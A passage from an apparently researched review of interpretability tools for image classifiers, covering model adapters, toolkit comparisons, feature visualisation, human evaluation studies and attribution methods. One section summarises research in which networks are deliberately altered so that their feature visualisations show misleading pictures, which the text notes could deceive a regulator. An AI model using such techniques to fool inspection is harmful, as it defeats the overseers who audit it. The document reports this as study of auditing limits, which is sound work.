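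Vision transformers also need conversion. A common type cuts a 224×224 image into a 14×14 grid of patches and represents each patch as a token, which is a list of 768 numbers. It adds one extra token that collects information for the final decision, so a layer outputs 197 tokens in a row. To draw a heatmap, the tool drops the extra token and arranges the other 196 in 14 rows of 14. If the model computes its logits from the extra token alone, the patch tokens that leave the last layer have no effect on the logits, so their gradients are all zero and a heatmap made from them is blank. In that case, the tool has to use an earlier layer.

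An adapter is code that hides these differences from the methods. Each method calls the same few functions, and only the adapter depends on how a particular model works.

```
prepare(image):
    resize, scale and normalise as in this model's training

run(image):
    switch the model to evaluation mode
    return the logits for prepare(image)
    (if the model ends in a softmax, return the softmax's input)

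read(image, layer, pass = 1):
    attach a hook that copies the layer's output on the chosen pass
    run(image), then remove the hook
    return as_grid(copy)

change(image, layer, edit):
    attach a hook that replaces the layer's output with edit(output)
    result = run(image), then remove the hook
    return result

gradient(image, target, layer):
    run(image), then go backwards from target to layer
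    return as_grid(gradient)

as_grid(block):
    if the block is a row of tokens:
        drop any token that doesn't represent a patch
        arrange the others by row and column
    return the block as channels × height × width

default_layer():
    log one run
    return the last block with a grid, after any branches have joined
```

A method that covers part of an image needs only "run". An embedding method calls "read" for many images, and feature visualisation calls "gradient" with the image itself as the layer.

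The toy network would make a good test of an adapter because its answers are easy to work out by hand. For the tagged photograph, "read" should return 8 at the bottom right of channel B. Setting that channel to zero with "change" should lower the horse logit from 5 to 1. The gradient of the horse logit should be 0.5 at all four positions in channel B, since the logit contains twice the mean of four numbers. A developer could write the ReLU as a module, as a function and in place, and confirm that the adapter gives the same answers each time.

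### What existing toolkits cover

*A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Grün, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2016) presented FeatureVis, an early general toolkit. It works on any convolutional network built from the standard layers of MatConvNet, a MATLAB library. FeatureVis can cover parts of an image, trace an activation back to the pixels in several ways, or make an image that strongly activates a chosen unit. It doesn't depend on how the network was scored in training, so it also works on networks that estimate depth or body position.

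The group used the tool to compare four networks whose error rates on ImageNet ranged from 41.8% for AlexNet to 23.4% for ResNet-101. They reported that the more accurate networks relied on more sharply focused features. They used only two photographs and judged the results by eye, so the comparison mainly illustrates how a common tool makes such work easy.

iNNvestigate, which Alber, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2018) introduced in *iNNvestigate neural networks!*, concentrates on attribution for Keras models. A user names a method, passes in a trained network and gets the result in about five lines of code. The library treats every method as a backward pass with its own rules for certain layers, so a developer who adds a method has to write only those rules. This design also limits which networks a method can handle. When the team displayed the results of each method on several well-known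 networks, they left a blank wherever a method didn't yet support the network. A single interface can thus accept many architectures while some of the methods behind it do not.

*TDHook* (Poupart, 2025) compares seven PyTorch libraries, including Poupart's own, also called TDHook. Captum is the most widely used and specialises in attribution. Inseq and TransformerLens are for language models, pyvene is for experiments that change activations, and Zennit provides one family of attribution methods. TensorDict is a format for handling several arrays of numbers as a group, which helps with models that have several inputs or outputs.

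| Library | Any PyTorch model | Supports TensorDict | General interface for changing activations | Methods can be combined | Ready-made methods | Code covered by tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captum | Yes | No | No | Partly | 35+ | 93% |
| Inseq | No | No | No | Partly | 15+ | Not given |
| NNsight | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 0 | Not given |
| pyvene | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | 0 | Not given |
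| TransformerLens | No | No | No | No | 0 | 75% |
| Zennit | Yes | No | No | Yes | 15+ | 99% |
| TDHook | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 25+ | 95% |

TDHook is the only library with a "yes" in all four yes-or-no columns, but Poupart writes that he chose the features "to highlight the tdhook library's strengths". One of them is support for TensorDict, the format he built TDHook around. Some of the table's entries are also debatable. TransformerLens gets a "no" for changing activations, although Johnson describes it as letting users read or modify them at set points in the model. A zero for ready-made methods means only that users must write the methods themselves, and NNsight gives them the activations and gradients to do so.

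Poupart also found that TDHook was up to twice as fast as Captum at a gradient-based attribution method when explaining several outputs at once, although Captum used memory efficiently. He recommends Captum to anyone who wants many attribution methods to choose from and has a model with one input and one output, such as an ordinary image classifier.

A tool that combines feature visualisation, attribution and embedding methods is better compared with other toolkits by which of these methods each includes. The next table adds ThingsVision, which Taylor and Kriegeskorte describe as a package for extracting activations and comparing how networks arrange a set of images.

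| Toolkit | Networks it accepts | Feature visualisation | Attribution | Embedding methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FeatureVis | Those built from standard MatConvNet layers | Yes | Yes | No |
| iNNvestigate | Keras networks, depending on the method | No | Yes | No |
| ThingsVision | A fixed collection | No | No | Yes |
| Captum | Any PyTorch model | No | Yes | No |
| NNsight | Any PyTorch model | User writes them | User writes them | User writes them |
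| TDHook | Any PyTorch model | Yes | Yes | Saves activations but draws no map |

In the versions their developers describe, none of these toolkits includes all three. TDHook comes closest. It can make an image that activates a unit or find such images in a dataset, and it has more than ten attribution methods. None of those methods works by covering parts of the image, which Poupart lists as future work. To get a map of embeddings, a user would save activations with TDHook and pass them to a separate program. CoRelAy and ViRelAy, two companions to Zennit, instead group and display the heatmaps of a whole dataset.

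### Should a general tool stay outside the network?

A black-box tool would avoid most of these difficulties because it needs no layer names or hooks. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) argue for this approach in *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning*. A team that replaces its model can explain the new one in the same way, and a team choosing between two very different models can compare them in the same terms. The explanation can also use units that people understand, such as regions of an image, even if the model uses something else. They were arguing mainly against the advice to use only simple models that people can read directly, such as short decision trees, and not against gradients or hooks.

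Their own method, LIME, approximates the model near one image with a much simpler one. It divides the image into regions, hides different combinations of them and records the model's output each time. It then picks the simple model g that minimises

mismatch between g and the real model near this image + complexity of g

Versions that resemble the original image more closely count for more in the mismatch. For the toy network, take the tagged photograph and divide it into the animal and the tag. The horse logit is 5 with both visible, 1 with only the animal, 4 with only the tag and 0 with neither. (LIME normally uses probabilities, but logits keep the sums simple.) A linear model fits all four results exactly:

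horse logit = 1 × (animal visible) + 4 × (tag visible)

Reading channels A and B would give a tool the same division. The black-box method is enough for examining a suspicious output on one photograph. But it doesn't show that a single channel responds to tags in every photograph, which would help a developer find other images with the same problem. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a flexible model may use the same feature differently depending on what else is in the image, so explanations of separate images can contradict one another and are hard to combine into an account of the whole model.

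Jessica Rumbelow, whose doctoral work was on model-agnostic interpretability, argues for methods that could also work on future models. When she founded the start-up Leap Labs, the company promised a "universal interpretability engine" in its launch post and stated that "future-proof methods make minimal assumptions about model architectures and data types". On this view, researchers risk spending years on tools for today's networks, only for a new design to make the tools useless. Black-box methods carry the least risk because they assume nothing about a model's interior, so they would work on a network, a decision tree or something nobody has invented yet.

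The usual reply is that a method can use a model's interior and still work on many architectures. TorchLens, for example, reads every operation and passed its own check on hundreds of different models. Gradients are also general, because any differentiable model has them. But a method that needs a special rule for each type of layer fails on a layer without one, as the blanks in iNNvestigate's results show. A method's assumptions therefore matter more than whether it looks inside the model. These tools would still fail on a system without gradients or layers, which is where Rumbelow's argument is strongest.

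The forum post *Why I'm not too worried about architecture-dependent mech interp methods* calls generality "a nice-to-have", arguing that explaining how any one advanced language model works would be the hard part and that explaining a second would be much easier. A commenter values generality because a method that works on several architectures is more likely to have found what the networks learned, rather than a quirk of one design. The post's argument applies less to image classifiers, which its author considers easier to understand. A developer who has to compare a ResNet with a U-Net also needs a tool that runs on both.

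Leap Labs released the *Leap Interpretability Engine*, which, according to its documentation, supports only image classifiers written in PyTorch or TensorFlow. The user supplies the image size, the class names and preferably the preprocessing function, and the model must return logits. For each class, the engine makes a "prototype", an image that maximises the model's output for that class. It also reports which other classes share features with the prototype, and it can mark the parts of a photograph that support a prediction. These functions cover feature visualisation and attribution but not maps of embeddings. The engine improves a prototype in up to 1,000 small steps of adjustable size, which suggests that it uses gradients, so it probably isn't strictly a black-box method.

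The launch post also objected to methods that depend on hand-tuned settings, but the engine has more than twenty settings. An important one controls how strongly the engine suppresses fine, noisy patterns in the prototype. Too high a value blurs the image, and too low a value leaves it noisy. The right value depends on the architecture and, according to Leap Labs, "is hard for us to predict", so the documentation advises users to start at zero and increase it gradually. The engine could run on many networks without code changes, but users still had to adjust its settings for each one.

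Leap has since moved on to using interpretability "to accelerate scientific discovery from data", as Rumbelow put it in a later LessWrong post under the name jessica mary. *The Discovery Engine* (2025) presents the resulting system, which combines deep learning with interpretability methods to find patterns in a scientific dataset. Leap says a few hundred samples are enough. According to a profile for the AI Conference, the company's first two markets are agricultural biology and materials science.

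## What does feature visualisation show, and when can its pictures be trusted?

Once an adapter can return the gradient of an activation with respect to the pixels, a tool can make a picture of what a unit responds to, a method called activation maximisation. For channel B of the toy network, a good picture would show scraps of text, giving a developer who had never noticed the tags a reason to look for them. The main alternative is to show dataset examples, the photographs that activate the unit most strongly.

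### Climbing from noise to a picture

The tool looks for

x* = the image x that maximises f(x) − λR(x)

where f(x) is the unit's activation, R(x) is a penalty for images that look unlike photographs, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. It starts from random noise and searches by gradient ascent, repeating the step

x ← x + η × (gradient of f(x) − λR(x) with respect to x)

with a small step size η. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) gives the plainest version, which has no penalty, and explains that the search can only aim for a local maximum. No small change to the final image would raise the activation, but a very different image might.

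The vertical-edge filter, with its columns of −1, 0 and +1, is simple enough to work out by hand. The gradient of its result with respect to the nine pixels is its nine weights. With η = 10 and no penalty, each step brightens the three right-hand pixels by 10 and darkens the three left-hand pixels by 10, which raises the result by 60. The middle pixels never change, so the starting noise stays there. The other six keep changing until they reach the limits of the pixel range.

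Now let R(x) be the sum of the squared differences between each pixel and mid-grey, with λ = 0.01. The search settles with the right-hand pixels 50 above mid-grey and the left-hand pixels 50 below, because at that point moving them further from mid-grey would raise the penalty as fast as the filter's response. The middle pixels fade to grey, so the penalty has removed noise unrelated to the filter.

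In a deep network, the gradient changes as different ReLUs switch on and off, so the tool has to recompute it at every step. The pictures in *Feature Visualization* took 2,560 steps each.

### Why the plain version gives noise

Without a penalty or other constraint, a deep network rarely gives a recognisable picture. The search fills the image with fine patterns that mean nothing to a person but activate the unit strongly. These patterns seem closely related to the tiny pixel changes that attackers use to alter a network's answer.

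According to *Feature Visualization*, part of the explanation is that pooling and some convolutions put fine patterns into the gradient. Max pooling passes the gradient back to only the largest of the four cells in a 2×2 window. A 3×3 convolution that moves two pixels at a time covers some pixels more often than others. These operations create a checkerboard of strong and weak gradients, which builds up in the image over many steps.

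Cleaning up the noise could also remove evidence of what the network uses. The forum post *Possible research directions to improve the mechanistic explanation of neural networks* raises the possibility that networks really use some of these fine patterns, and cites an experiment in which changing one pixel fooled a network on 68% of test images. Its author became less worried after Chris Olah, who co-wrote *Feature Visualization*, explained that his team's later work on GoogLeNet relied mainly on random transformations rather than heavier constraints. Even so, a clean picture can't show whether a network uses patterns that people can't see.

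### What the regularisers change

A regulariser is anything that steers the search towards more natural images. The simplest ones penalise differences between neighbouring pixels or blur the image after every step. They reduce the noise but also weaken real edges.

Random transformations have less of this problem. Before each step, the tool shifts, rotates and rescales the image slightly, then computes the gradient for the altered version. A pattern that works only when it lines up exactly with the pooling windows loses its effect after a shift of one pixel, but a dog's ear remains recognisable. *Feature Visualization* used shifts of up to 16 pixels, scaling of up to 5% and rotations of up to 5 degrees, followed by another shift of up to 8 pixels.

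With Fourier parametrisation, the tool adjusts the wave patterns that add up to an image instead of adjusting its pixels. These waves range from broad shading to very fine stripes. Each has a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (where its light and dark bands fall). In photographs, broad waves are much stronger than fine ones. The tool scales the waves so that each step changes the broad ones more, but fine detail can still build up if the gradient keeps pointing towards it. The method gave better pictures sooner, although its developers couldn't tell whether it only speeds up the search or also leads to a different local maximum.

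On deeper networks, fine detail does build up. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, made Fourier pictures for every class of a vision transformer and found far more strength in the fine waves than ImageNet photographs have. Their own method, MACO, fixes all the magnitudes at the average for ImageNet and lets the tool change only the phases:

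φ* = the phases φ that maximise the average of f(τ(image with magnitudes r and phases φ)) over random transformations τ

Here r is the list of fixed magnitudes. The fine stripes can't become stronger than they are in an average photograph, so MACO needs no penalty and no λ. Its only transformations are added noise and random crops that cover about a quarter of the image on average. People recognise objects mainly by phase, which the search can still change.

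Fel and colleagues compared the methods by making 500 pictures of class logits for each of three networks and giving them to six other classifiers. For pictures made from a version of ResNet, VGG16 assigned the intended class to 90% of the MACO pictures and 20% of the Fourier pictures. For MobileNet, the figures were 93% and 36%. A picture that other networks recognise must contain something typical of the class, but it could still leave out a quirk of the network under study. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that a picture may have to depart from the magnitudes of natural images to reveal a spurious feature. They also found that removing the crops and noise from MACO increased activation, raising the average logit from about 5 to 11.7, but made the pictures less like photographs.

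A tool could go further and search only among the outputs of a generator, a separate network that produces realistic images. This gives the most realistic pictures, but nobody can tell which details come from the generator and which from the network under study. For example, a realistic horse might appear only because the generator is good at producing horses.

Researchers are still working on this trade-off. *VITAL* (2025) describes a method that matches the statistics of a picture's activations to those of real images. In its tests the pictures beat MACO's, and two user studies found them easier to interpret, though they sometimes look like paintings. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) argues that hand-designed regularisers may introduce outside biases and proposes replacing them with a method called EnergyDPS.

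### Why one set of settings isn't enough

Researchers developed most of these techniques on GoogLeNet, also called Inception-V1. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, needed comparable pictures from several networks and found that the usual settings didn't transfer. The best number of steps, and the best weight for the term that keeps several pictures of one unit different from each other, depended on the network and the layer, and in extreme cases on the individual unit. Leap Labs had a similar problem with the noise setting in its engine.

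Their solution was to keep the goal fixed and adjust the settings to meet it. The program takes at least 2,500 steps, then stops when the gradient, averaged over a long window, is no longer shrinking. To set the weight, it records the unit's highest activation on any dataset photograph, then searches for the largest weight at which the pictures still activate the unit at least that strongly. One batch takes 2 to 90 minutes on an older graphics card, so a tool couldn't do this for every unit in a large network while the user waits.

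A general tool should therefore default to a procedure for choosing settings rather than fixed values taken from GoogLeNet. MACO is a reasonable starting point because it has few settings and has worked on both convolutional networks and transformers. The tool should stop optimising when progress stops, then show how strongly the picture activates the unit beside the activation from the strongest photograph. If the picture scores lower, the search has missed something that the unit responds to, or the constraint is too tight. If it scores ten times higher, it may be a poor guide to how the unit responds to photographs.

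The network itself also needs checking. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, found that the version of GoogLeNet in Lucent, a popular PyTorch library for feature visualisation, had small differences in its normalisation layers, introduced when Lucent's developers converted the network from TensorFlow. These changed the network's behaviour significantly, so anyone who compared Lucent's pictures with the originals would have been comparing two different networks.

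### Choosing what to maximise

The same search can have many targets, and they answer different questions.

| Target | What the tool maximises | What the picture tends to show |
|---|---|---|
| Single position | One activation in the block | The pattern once, in one part of the image |
| Channel | The channel's mean over all positions | The pattern repeated across the image |
| Class logit | The score of one class | Whatever counts as evidence for the class |
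| Direction | A weighted sum of several channels | What the channels respond to together |
| Autoencoder feature | One output of a sparse autoencoder | A pattern that may be spread over many channels |

In the toy network, the horse logit is mean(A) + 2 × mean(B), so raising channel B increases the logit twice as much as raising channel A by the same amount. A picture that maximises the logit would probably be full of text tags. That would be a strong clue that the network relies on the tags, but a less extreme mixture might look like a badly drawn horse. Separate pictures of channels A and B would be easier to read. For a class, the logit is usually a better target than the probability, because the probability also depends on the evidence for the other classes.

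Visualising a direction is useful when several channels work together. *Feature Visualization* shows that adding a unit for black-and-white images to a unit for mosaics gives a picture of a black-and-white mosaic. But random directions also often give pictures that seem meaningful, though less often than single units do. The forum post on research directions treats this as a problem for the whole method. At the least, it means that a picture that makes sense to a person isn't good evidence that the network uses that unit or direction as a separate concept.

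### Units that respond to several things

The GoogLeNet unit that responds to cat faces, fox faces and car bodies is a typical polysemantic unit. Suppose such a unit outputs the larger of its responses to cats and cars, and the starting noise gives 0.3 for cats and 0.2 for cars. The gradient depends only on the larger response, so the search draws a cat and the developer doesn't learn that the unit also responds to cars. If the unit adds the two responses instead, the search may produce a blend that is neither cat nor car.

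Making several pictures at once can help. The tool adds a diversity term, which rewards the pictures for differing from one another. For each picture, it multiplies every pair of channels position by position and adds up the products:

G(i, j) = sum over positions of (channel i × channel j)

These sums describe which patterns occur together, regardless of where they appear. The tool lowers the total score when two pictures have similar sums. In *Feature Visualization*, one unit's single picture seemed to show the tops of dogs' heads, with eyes. Some of the diverse pictures had no eyes, which suggested that fur was the common element. The dataset examples included a spoon with a similar colour and texture. The similarity penalty can also add unrelated details just to make the pictures differ, so the extra pictures need checking too.

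Polysemantic units may arise because a network represents more features than it has channels, by giving each feature its own combination of channels. Researchers call this superposition. If it's correct, single channels are the wrong targets, and the tool first has to find the combinations. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that tries to do this. It approximates the list of activations x at one position as

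x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

where b is a constant, each d is a direction (a fixed combination of channels) and each f says how strongly that feature is present. There are usually more features than channels. Training minimises the error of the approximation while keeping most of the f values at zero, often through a penalty on their total size. The original network's weights don't change.

Gorton trained sparse autoencoders on five early layers of GoogLeNet, with two to eight times as many features as channels. Earlier researchers had found channels that respond to curves at different angles, but some angles had no channel. The autoencoder found features for several of these missing angles. Another channel responded to curves in two very different orientations, and the autoencoder split it mainly into three features, one for each orientation and a third that still responded to both. When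 Gorton strengthened the sparsity penalty, the third feature shrank and the other two grew, which suggests that the third was a flaw in the autoencoder rather than a real double-curve detector. Gorton presents these as examples, not as a systematic comparison.

GoogLeNet's parallel branches caused difficulty here too. To save computing time, Gorton first trained autoencoders on one branch at a time in two of the layers, assuming that each feature would stay within a branch. A later run on all the branches together showed that many features were spread across them. Even the most concentrated feature had only about 80% of its weight in the branch that contains most of the curve detectors. A tool should therefore train an autoencoder on all the branches together. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (Bozoukov, 2025) applies the method to later layers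 and reports that several branches specialise in particular kinds of feature.

Once an autoencoder has been trained, its features can be visualised like any other unit. *SALVE* (2025) describes doing this by activation maximisation, with random transformations and penalties on large pixel values and on differences between neighbouring pixels. Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2025), in *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, used MACO instead. To test whether the autoencoder was worth adding, they found the six units that contributed most to the classifier's prediction for each photograph, made one picture that activated all six, and checked whether the classifier made the same prediction for that picture.

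| Network | Accuracy on pictures of ordinary units | Accuracy on pictures of autoencoder features |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 92% | 80% |
| ResNet-50 | 92% | 83% |
| ResNet-50, trained without labels (DINO) | 79% | 48% |
| Vision transformer | 11% | 99% |
| Vision transformer, trained without labels (DINO) | 8% | 89% |

The autoencoder was essential for transformers but made the pictures worse, by this measure, for the convolutional networks. The test combined six units in one picture, so it doesn't contradict Gorton's finding that single channels in GoogLeNet mix several meanings. But it suggests that a tool for convolutional networks can start with ordinary channels and offer the autoencoder as an option, particularly as training one takes a lot of data (Gorton used 5 billion lists of activations for each).

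It's also hard to tell whether an autoencoder has found features that people can understand. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) compared the standard measures, such as approximation error, how few features are active and how distinct their directions are. They added a test in which a language model uses captions of image patches to infer what a feature responds to, then predicts its activation on other patches. The standard measures didn't correlate with one another or with the new test. The team studied transformers, so convolutional networks may differ, but a low approximation error isn't enough reason to trust a feature's picture.

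### Do the pictures help people predict a unit?

If a picture shows what a unit responds to, someone who studies the picture should be able to predict which photographs activate the unit. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested this on GoogLeNet in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. Participants saw nine images that produced very high activation in a channel and nine that produced very low activation. These reference images were either synthetic, made with the method from *Feature Visualization*, or photographs from a dataset. Participants then chose which of two new photographs would activate the channel more.

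The ten participants in the main experiment chose correctly 82% of the time with synthetic pictures and 92% with photographs, where guessing would give 50%. Their correct answers were also about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. Without any reference images, they were close to chance. In a second experiment, 23 people scored 72% with synthetic pictures and 91% with photographs. When people saw only one strongly activating image, the scores fell to about 65% and 73%. Experts did no better than lay people, and channels that researchers had picked for their clear pictures were not significantly easier than random ones.

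Borowski and colleagues defend using a test based on photographs to compare synthetic pictures with photographs. They argue that people usually want to know how a network treats natural images, and that synthetic pictures were supposed to reveal this more precisely. The test may seem unfair, but a more serious limitation is that both new photographs came from the extremes of the channel's range, which made choosing between them as easy as possible.

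Zimmermann and colleagues extended the experiment to nine networks. They chose 84 units at random from each and collected answers from about 30 people per unit in each condition. More than 1,900 people took part, and 76,000 answers passed the quality checks. With photographs as references, people answered correctly around 80% of the time for every network. No network was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, the oldest and smallest, and the modern ConvNeXt and the vision transformers were harder. Synthetic pictures helped less than photographs for every network tested with both. The transformers were tested only with photographs because the team found no sound way to make synthetic pictures for them.

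The team then made the choice harder for two of the networks by taking the new photographs from just inside the ends of the activation range, at the 99th percentile, instead of from the very ends. Scores with photographs as references fell sharply, and for ResNet-50 those with synthetic pictures fell almost to chance. A channel's distribution of activations had no separate peak at the top that might have explained the drop. Knowing what activates a unit most told people little about images that activate it somewhat less.

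Much of this evidence comes from one overlapping group of researchers in Tübingen, but another team, Fel and colleagues, has run a similar test. They showed 174 people two copies of a photograph with different parts covered and asked which copy would activate a class logit more. People who had seen MACO pictures did better than those who had seen Fourier pictures, who did not do significantly better than those who had seen no pictures. Better regularisers can therefore help people make these predictions, although the experiment didn't compare MACO pictures with dataset photographs.

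### Scoring units without people

Such experiments are too expensive for routine use. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would cost about $25,000. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants with DreamSim, a program that rates how similar two images look and that its developers fitted to human judgements. The program compares each new photograph with both sets of reference images:

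Δ = average similarity to the activating set − average similarity to the opposite set

The strongly activating photograph should have the higher Δ. The machine interpretability score is the estimated probability of choosing it correctly, averaged over 20 pairs:

score = average of σ(α × (Δ of the activating photograph − Δ of the other photograph))

where σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and α is a constant that the team fitted to a small part of the human data.

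The score correlates with the human results at 0.98 when averaged by network and 0.80 for single units, where random variation in the human answers would limit even a perfect score to a correlation of about 0.82. To test the score on new units, the team picked the 42 highest-scoring and 42 lowest-scoring units in both GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, and 236 people did the original task on them. People found the high-scoring units easiest and the low-scoring units hardest.

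The researchers then scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks. More accurate networks tended to have units that were less interpretable, so choosing a network by accuracy may make it harder to inspect. These results are for dataset photographs, and the score depends on the kind of reference image. A general tool could use the score to flag units whose examples have no obvious common element. The score can't confirm an interpretation, since it only measures whether the images look alike.

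### Can a convincing picture be wrong?

A picture might also be clear and still misrepresent the unit. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built networks in which this happens on purpose. They took a GoogLeNet unit F that responds to feathers and a unit D that responds to doughnuts. They then trained a small classifier E to output 1 for photographs and 0 for synthetic pictures, including the noise at the start of the search. A simplified version of their circuit is

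A = ReLU(D − kE) + ReLU(F − k(1 − E))

where k is a very large number, such as 1,000. Suppose a photograph of feathers gives F = 20 and D = 1. Since E = 1, the doughnut part is ReLU(1 − 1,000) = 0 and A is 20. During activation maximisation, E = 0, so the feather part is 0 and A equals D. The unit responds to feathers in photographs, but its picture shows a doughnut.

The team did this to every unit in the last layer, and the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. A variant made the pictures show the Mona Lisa. On a ResNet-50, the team used no classifier. Instead, they added units that stay at zero for every photograph and switch on only at the much higher activations that synthetic pictures reach. All 512 pictures in one layer became almost identical, and accuracy didn't change. A company could therefore deceive a regulator who relied on pictures to inspect its network.

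Ordinary developers don't sabotage their own networks, so Geirhos and colleagues also tested an unmodified GoogLeNet. If a picture of a class explains how the network recognises it, the picture and the photographs should activate similar channels on the way to the last layer. For each layer, they computed the correlation between activations and rescaled it:

(picture and photographs of its class − photographs of different classes) ÷ (photographs of the same class − photographs of different classes)

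Each term is an average correlation. A result of 1 means that the picture resembles photographs of its class as much as those photographs resemble one another, and 0 means that it resembles them no more than photographs of another class do. The result was close to 0 through the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third.

The paper also includes a theorem about what the most and least activating images can guarantee. Suppose someone knows both images and the activations they produce, and uses them to predict the unit's activation on every other image. For any method of prediction and any unit, there is another unit with the same two images and the same two activations for which

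largest error ≥ (highest activation − lowest activation) ÷ 2

Always predicting the midpoint of the range gives an error of at most half the range, so the two images don't improve the worst-case guarantee. The theorem covers neural networks in general, including those produced by ordinary training. Geirhos and colleagues prove related results for simpler functions, and the limitation applies even to a weighted sum of two or more pixels.

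A feature visualisation shows which pixels raise a filter's response, but not how much each one matters. Suppose pixels range from 0 to 1, and the edge filter's right-hand weights are changed from the usual 1, 1 and 1 to 2.8, 0.1 and 0.1. Both versions respond most to an image that is dark on the left and bright on the right, and both reach a maximum of 3. But if only the top right pixel is bright, the usual filter gives 1 and the changed one gives 2.8.

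### How far the criticism goes

The three parts of this argument are not equally strong. As Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge, the manipulated networks require someone to change the model on purpose. That is a concern for an outside auditor, but it is unlikely to be a problem for a developer inspecting a network from their own training run.

The comparison of activations is more relevant to everyday use, but a low result has more than one explanation. *Feature Visualization* argues that synthetic pictures have the advantage of separating what causes an activation from what merely accompanies it. A synthetic picture of a bird class without sky or branches should therefore activate some layers differently from photographs of birds. This explains a low result less well in the middle of the network, where channels respond to parts of objects that should appear in both kinds of picture. The test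 also used only class pictures made with the older Fourier method, so it doesn't show how MACO pictures or pictures of hidden channels would do.

The theorem concerns worst-case guarantees, so it doesn't imply that pictures of real units are useless. The participants who chose correctly 82% of the time learned something from them. But in Zimmermann and colleagues' harder test, which used other participants, synthetic pictures of ResNet-50's units were almost no help once the photographs became slightly less extreme. The theorem allows this kind of failure. Geirhos and colleagues consider the pictures useful for exploring a network, but they advise against using them to confirm a hypothesis and recommend always combining them with other evidence, including dataset examples.

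### Showing photographs beside the pictures

Dataset examples and synthetic pictures have different weaknesses. The photographs that most strongly activate a feather detector mostly show birds, so a viewer can't tell whether the unit responds to feathers, beaks or the sky behind the birds. A synthetic picture may isolate the feathers, but it can miss a second feature that also activates the unit. Photographs can reveal that feature, and they show how the unit responds to real images.

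A tool that shows only the nine photographs that activate a unit most can suggest that the unit has one clear meaning, even when other things activate it more weakly. Gorton divided the range from zero to the highest activation into ten equal intervals and sampled photographs at random from each. A general tool could do the same from activations it has already saved, with almost no extra computation. Borowski and colleagues didn't test whether people do better with photographs and synthetic pictures together, so the case for showing both rests on their different weaknesses. Someone with access to the model can also manipulate which photographs activate a unit most, so an auditor can't rely on them completely either.

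In the toy network, the photographs that activate channel B most would all show horses with tags, so a developer could mistake the channel for a horse detector. A synthetic picture of text with no horse would suggest that the channel responds to the tag instead. To test this, the developer could paste the tag onto a photograph of a car. If channel A stays at 0 and the mean of channel B rises to 2, the horse logit becomes 4 while the car logit stays at 3, so the network labels the car a horse.

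## Which attribution methods carry over between architectures, and how can a heatmap be checked?

A developer can see from a picture of channel B that the channel responds to text, but needs an attribution method to find out how much the text mattered in a particular photograph. The methods below appear in order of how easily they transfer between architectures, from occlusion, which works on almost any model, to layer-wise relevance propagation, which often requires rewriting the network.

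### Occlusion

An occlusion method covers one patch of the image at a time and records how far the logit falls:

score of a patch = f(image) − f(image with that patch covered)

where f is the logit of the class to be explained. In the toy network's tagged photograph, the tag scores 5 − 1 = 4 and the animal scores 5 − 4 = 1.

Occlusion is a black-box method that needs only the model's output, but it is slow. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2020) moves a 32×32-pixel patch 16 pixels at a time, which takes 13×13 = 169 runs for a 224×224 image. Halving the step would take about four times as many runs.

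Covering one patch at a time also misses duplicated evidence. Suppose another network's horse logit is 5 if it detects either the animal or the tag, and 0 if it detects neither. Covering only one changes nothing, so both score 0. Shapley values, from game theory, solve this by averaging a region's effect over every order in which the regions could appear. The tag adds 5 if it appears first and 0 if it appears second, so it scores 2.5, and so does the animal. The number of combinations doubles with each extra region, so practical versions test only a sample.

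### Plain gradients and integrated gradients

The simplest gradient method scores each pixel by the absolute value of the logit's gradient with respect to that pixel. It works on any differentiable model.

A gradient measures how sensitive the output is to an activation, not how much that activation contributed. The gradient of the toy network's horse logit is 0.5 at all four positions of channel B, although the tag activates only one of them. Multiplying each gradient by its activation gives 0.5 × 8 = 4 at the bottom right and 0 elsewhere, which is the tag's contribution to the logit.

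Gradients in deep networks are noisy. Samek and colleagues ran successive video frames of a weightlifter through VGG-16, an older convolutional network, and the gradient changed much faster than the "barbell" score it was supposed to explain. SmoothGrad reduces this noise by adding random noise to many copies of the image and averaging their gradients.

A gradient can also be zero for a pixel that matters. Suppose an output rises with a pixel's value until the value reaches 1, then stays flat. If the pixel is at 2, the gradient is 0, even though the pixel has raised the output by 1. Integrated gradients avoids this by starting from a baseline b, an image meant to contain no evidence, and moving in a straight line to the real image x:

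score of pixel i = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × average gradient for pixel i along the line from b to x

With b = 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second half. The average is 0.5, so the score is 2 × 0.5 = 1, as it should be. Over a whole image, the scores add up to f(image) − f(baseline).

Integrated gradients requires only ordinary gradients from the network, so it carries over between architectures as easily as the plain gradient method. But it also requires choosing a baseline. With a black baseline, the factor xᵢ − bᵢ is 0 for every black pixel, so a dark spot on a skin photograph could receive almost no attribution even if the network relied on it.

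### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM, short for gradient-weighted class activation mapping, explains a logit at the level of a hidden layer. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, first compute a weight for each channel in the last convolutional layer, then use the weights to combine the channels into one map:

weight of a channel = average, over all positions, of the logit's gradient with respect to that channel

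map at a position = ReLU(sum over channels of weight × activation at that position)

The ReLU keeps only evidence in favour of the class.

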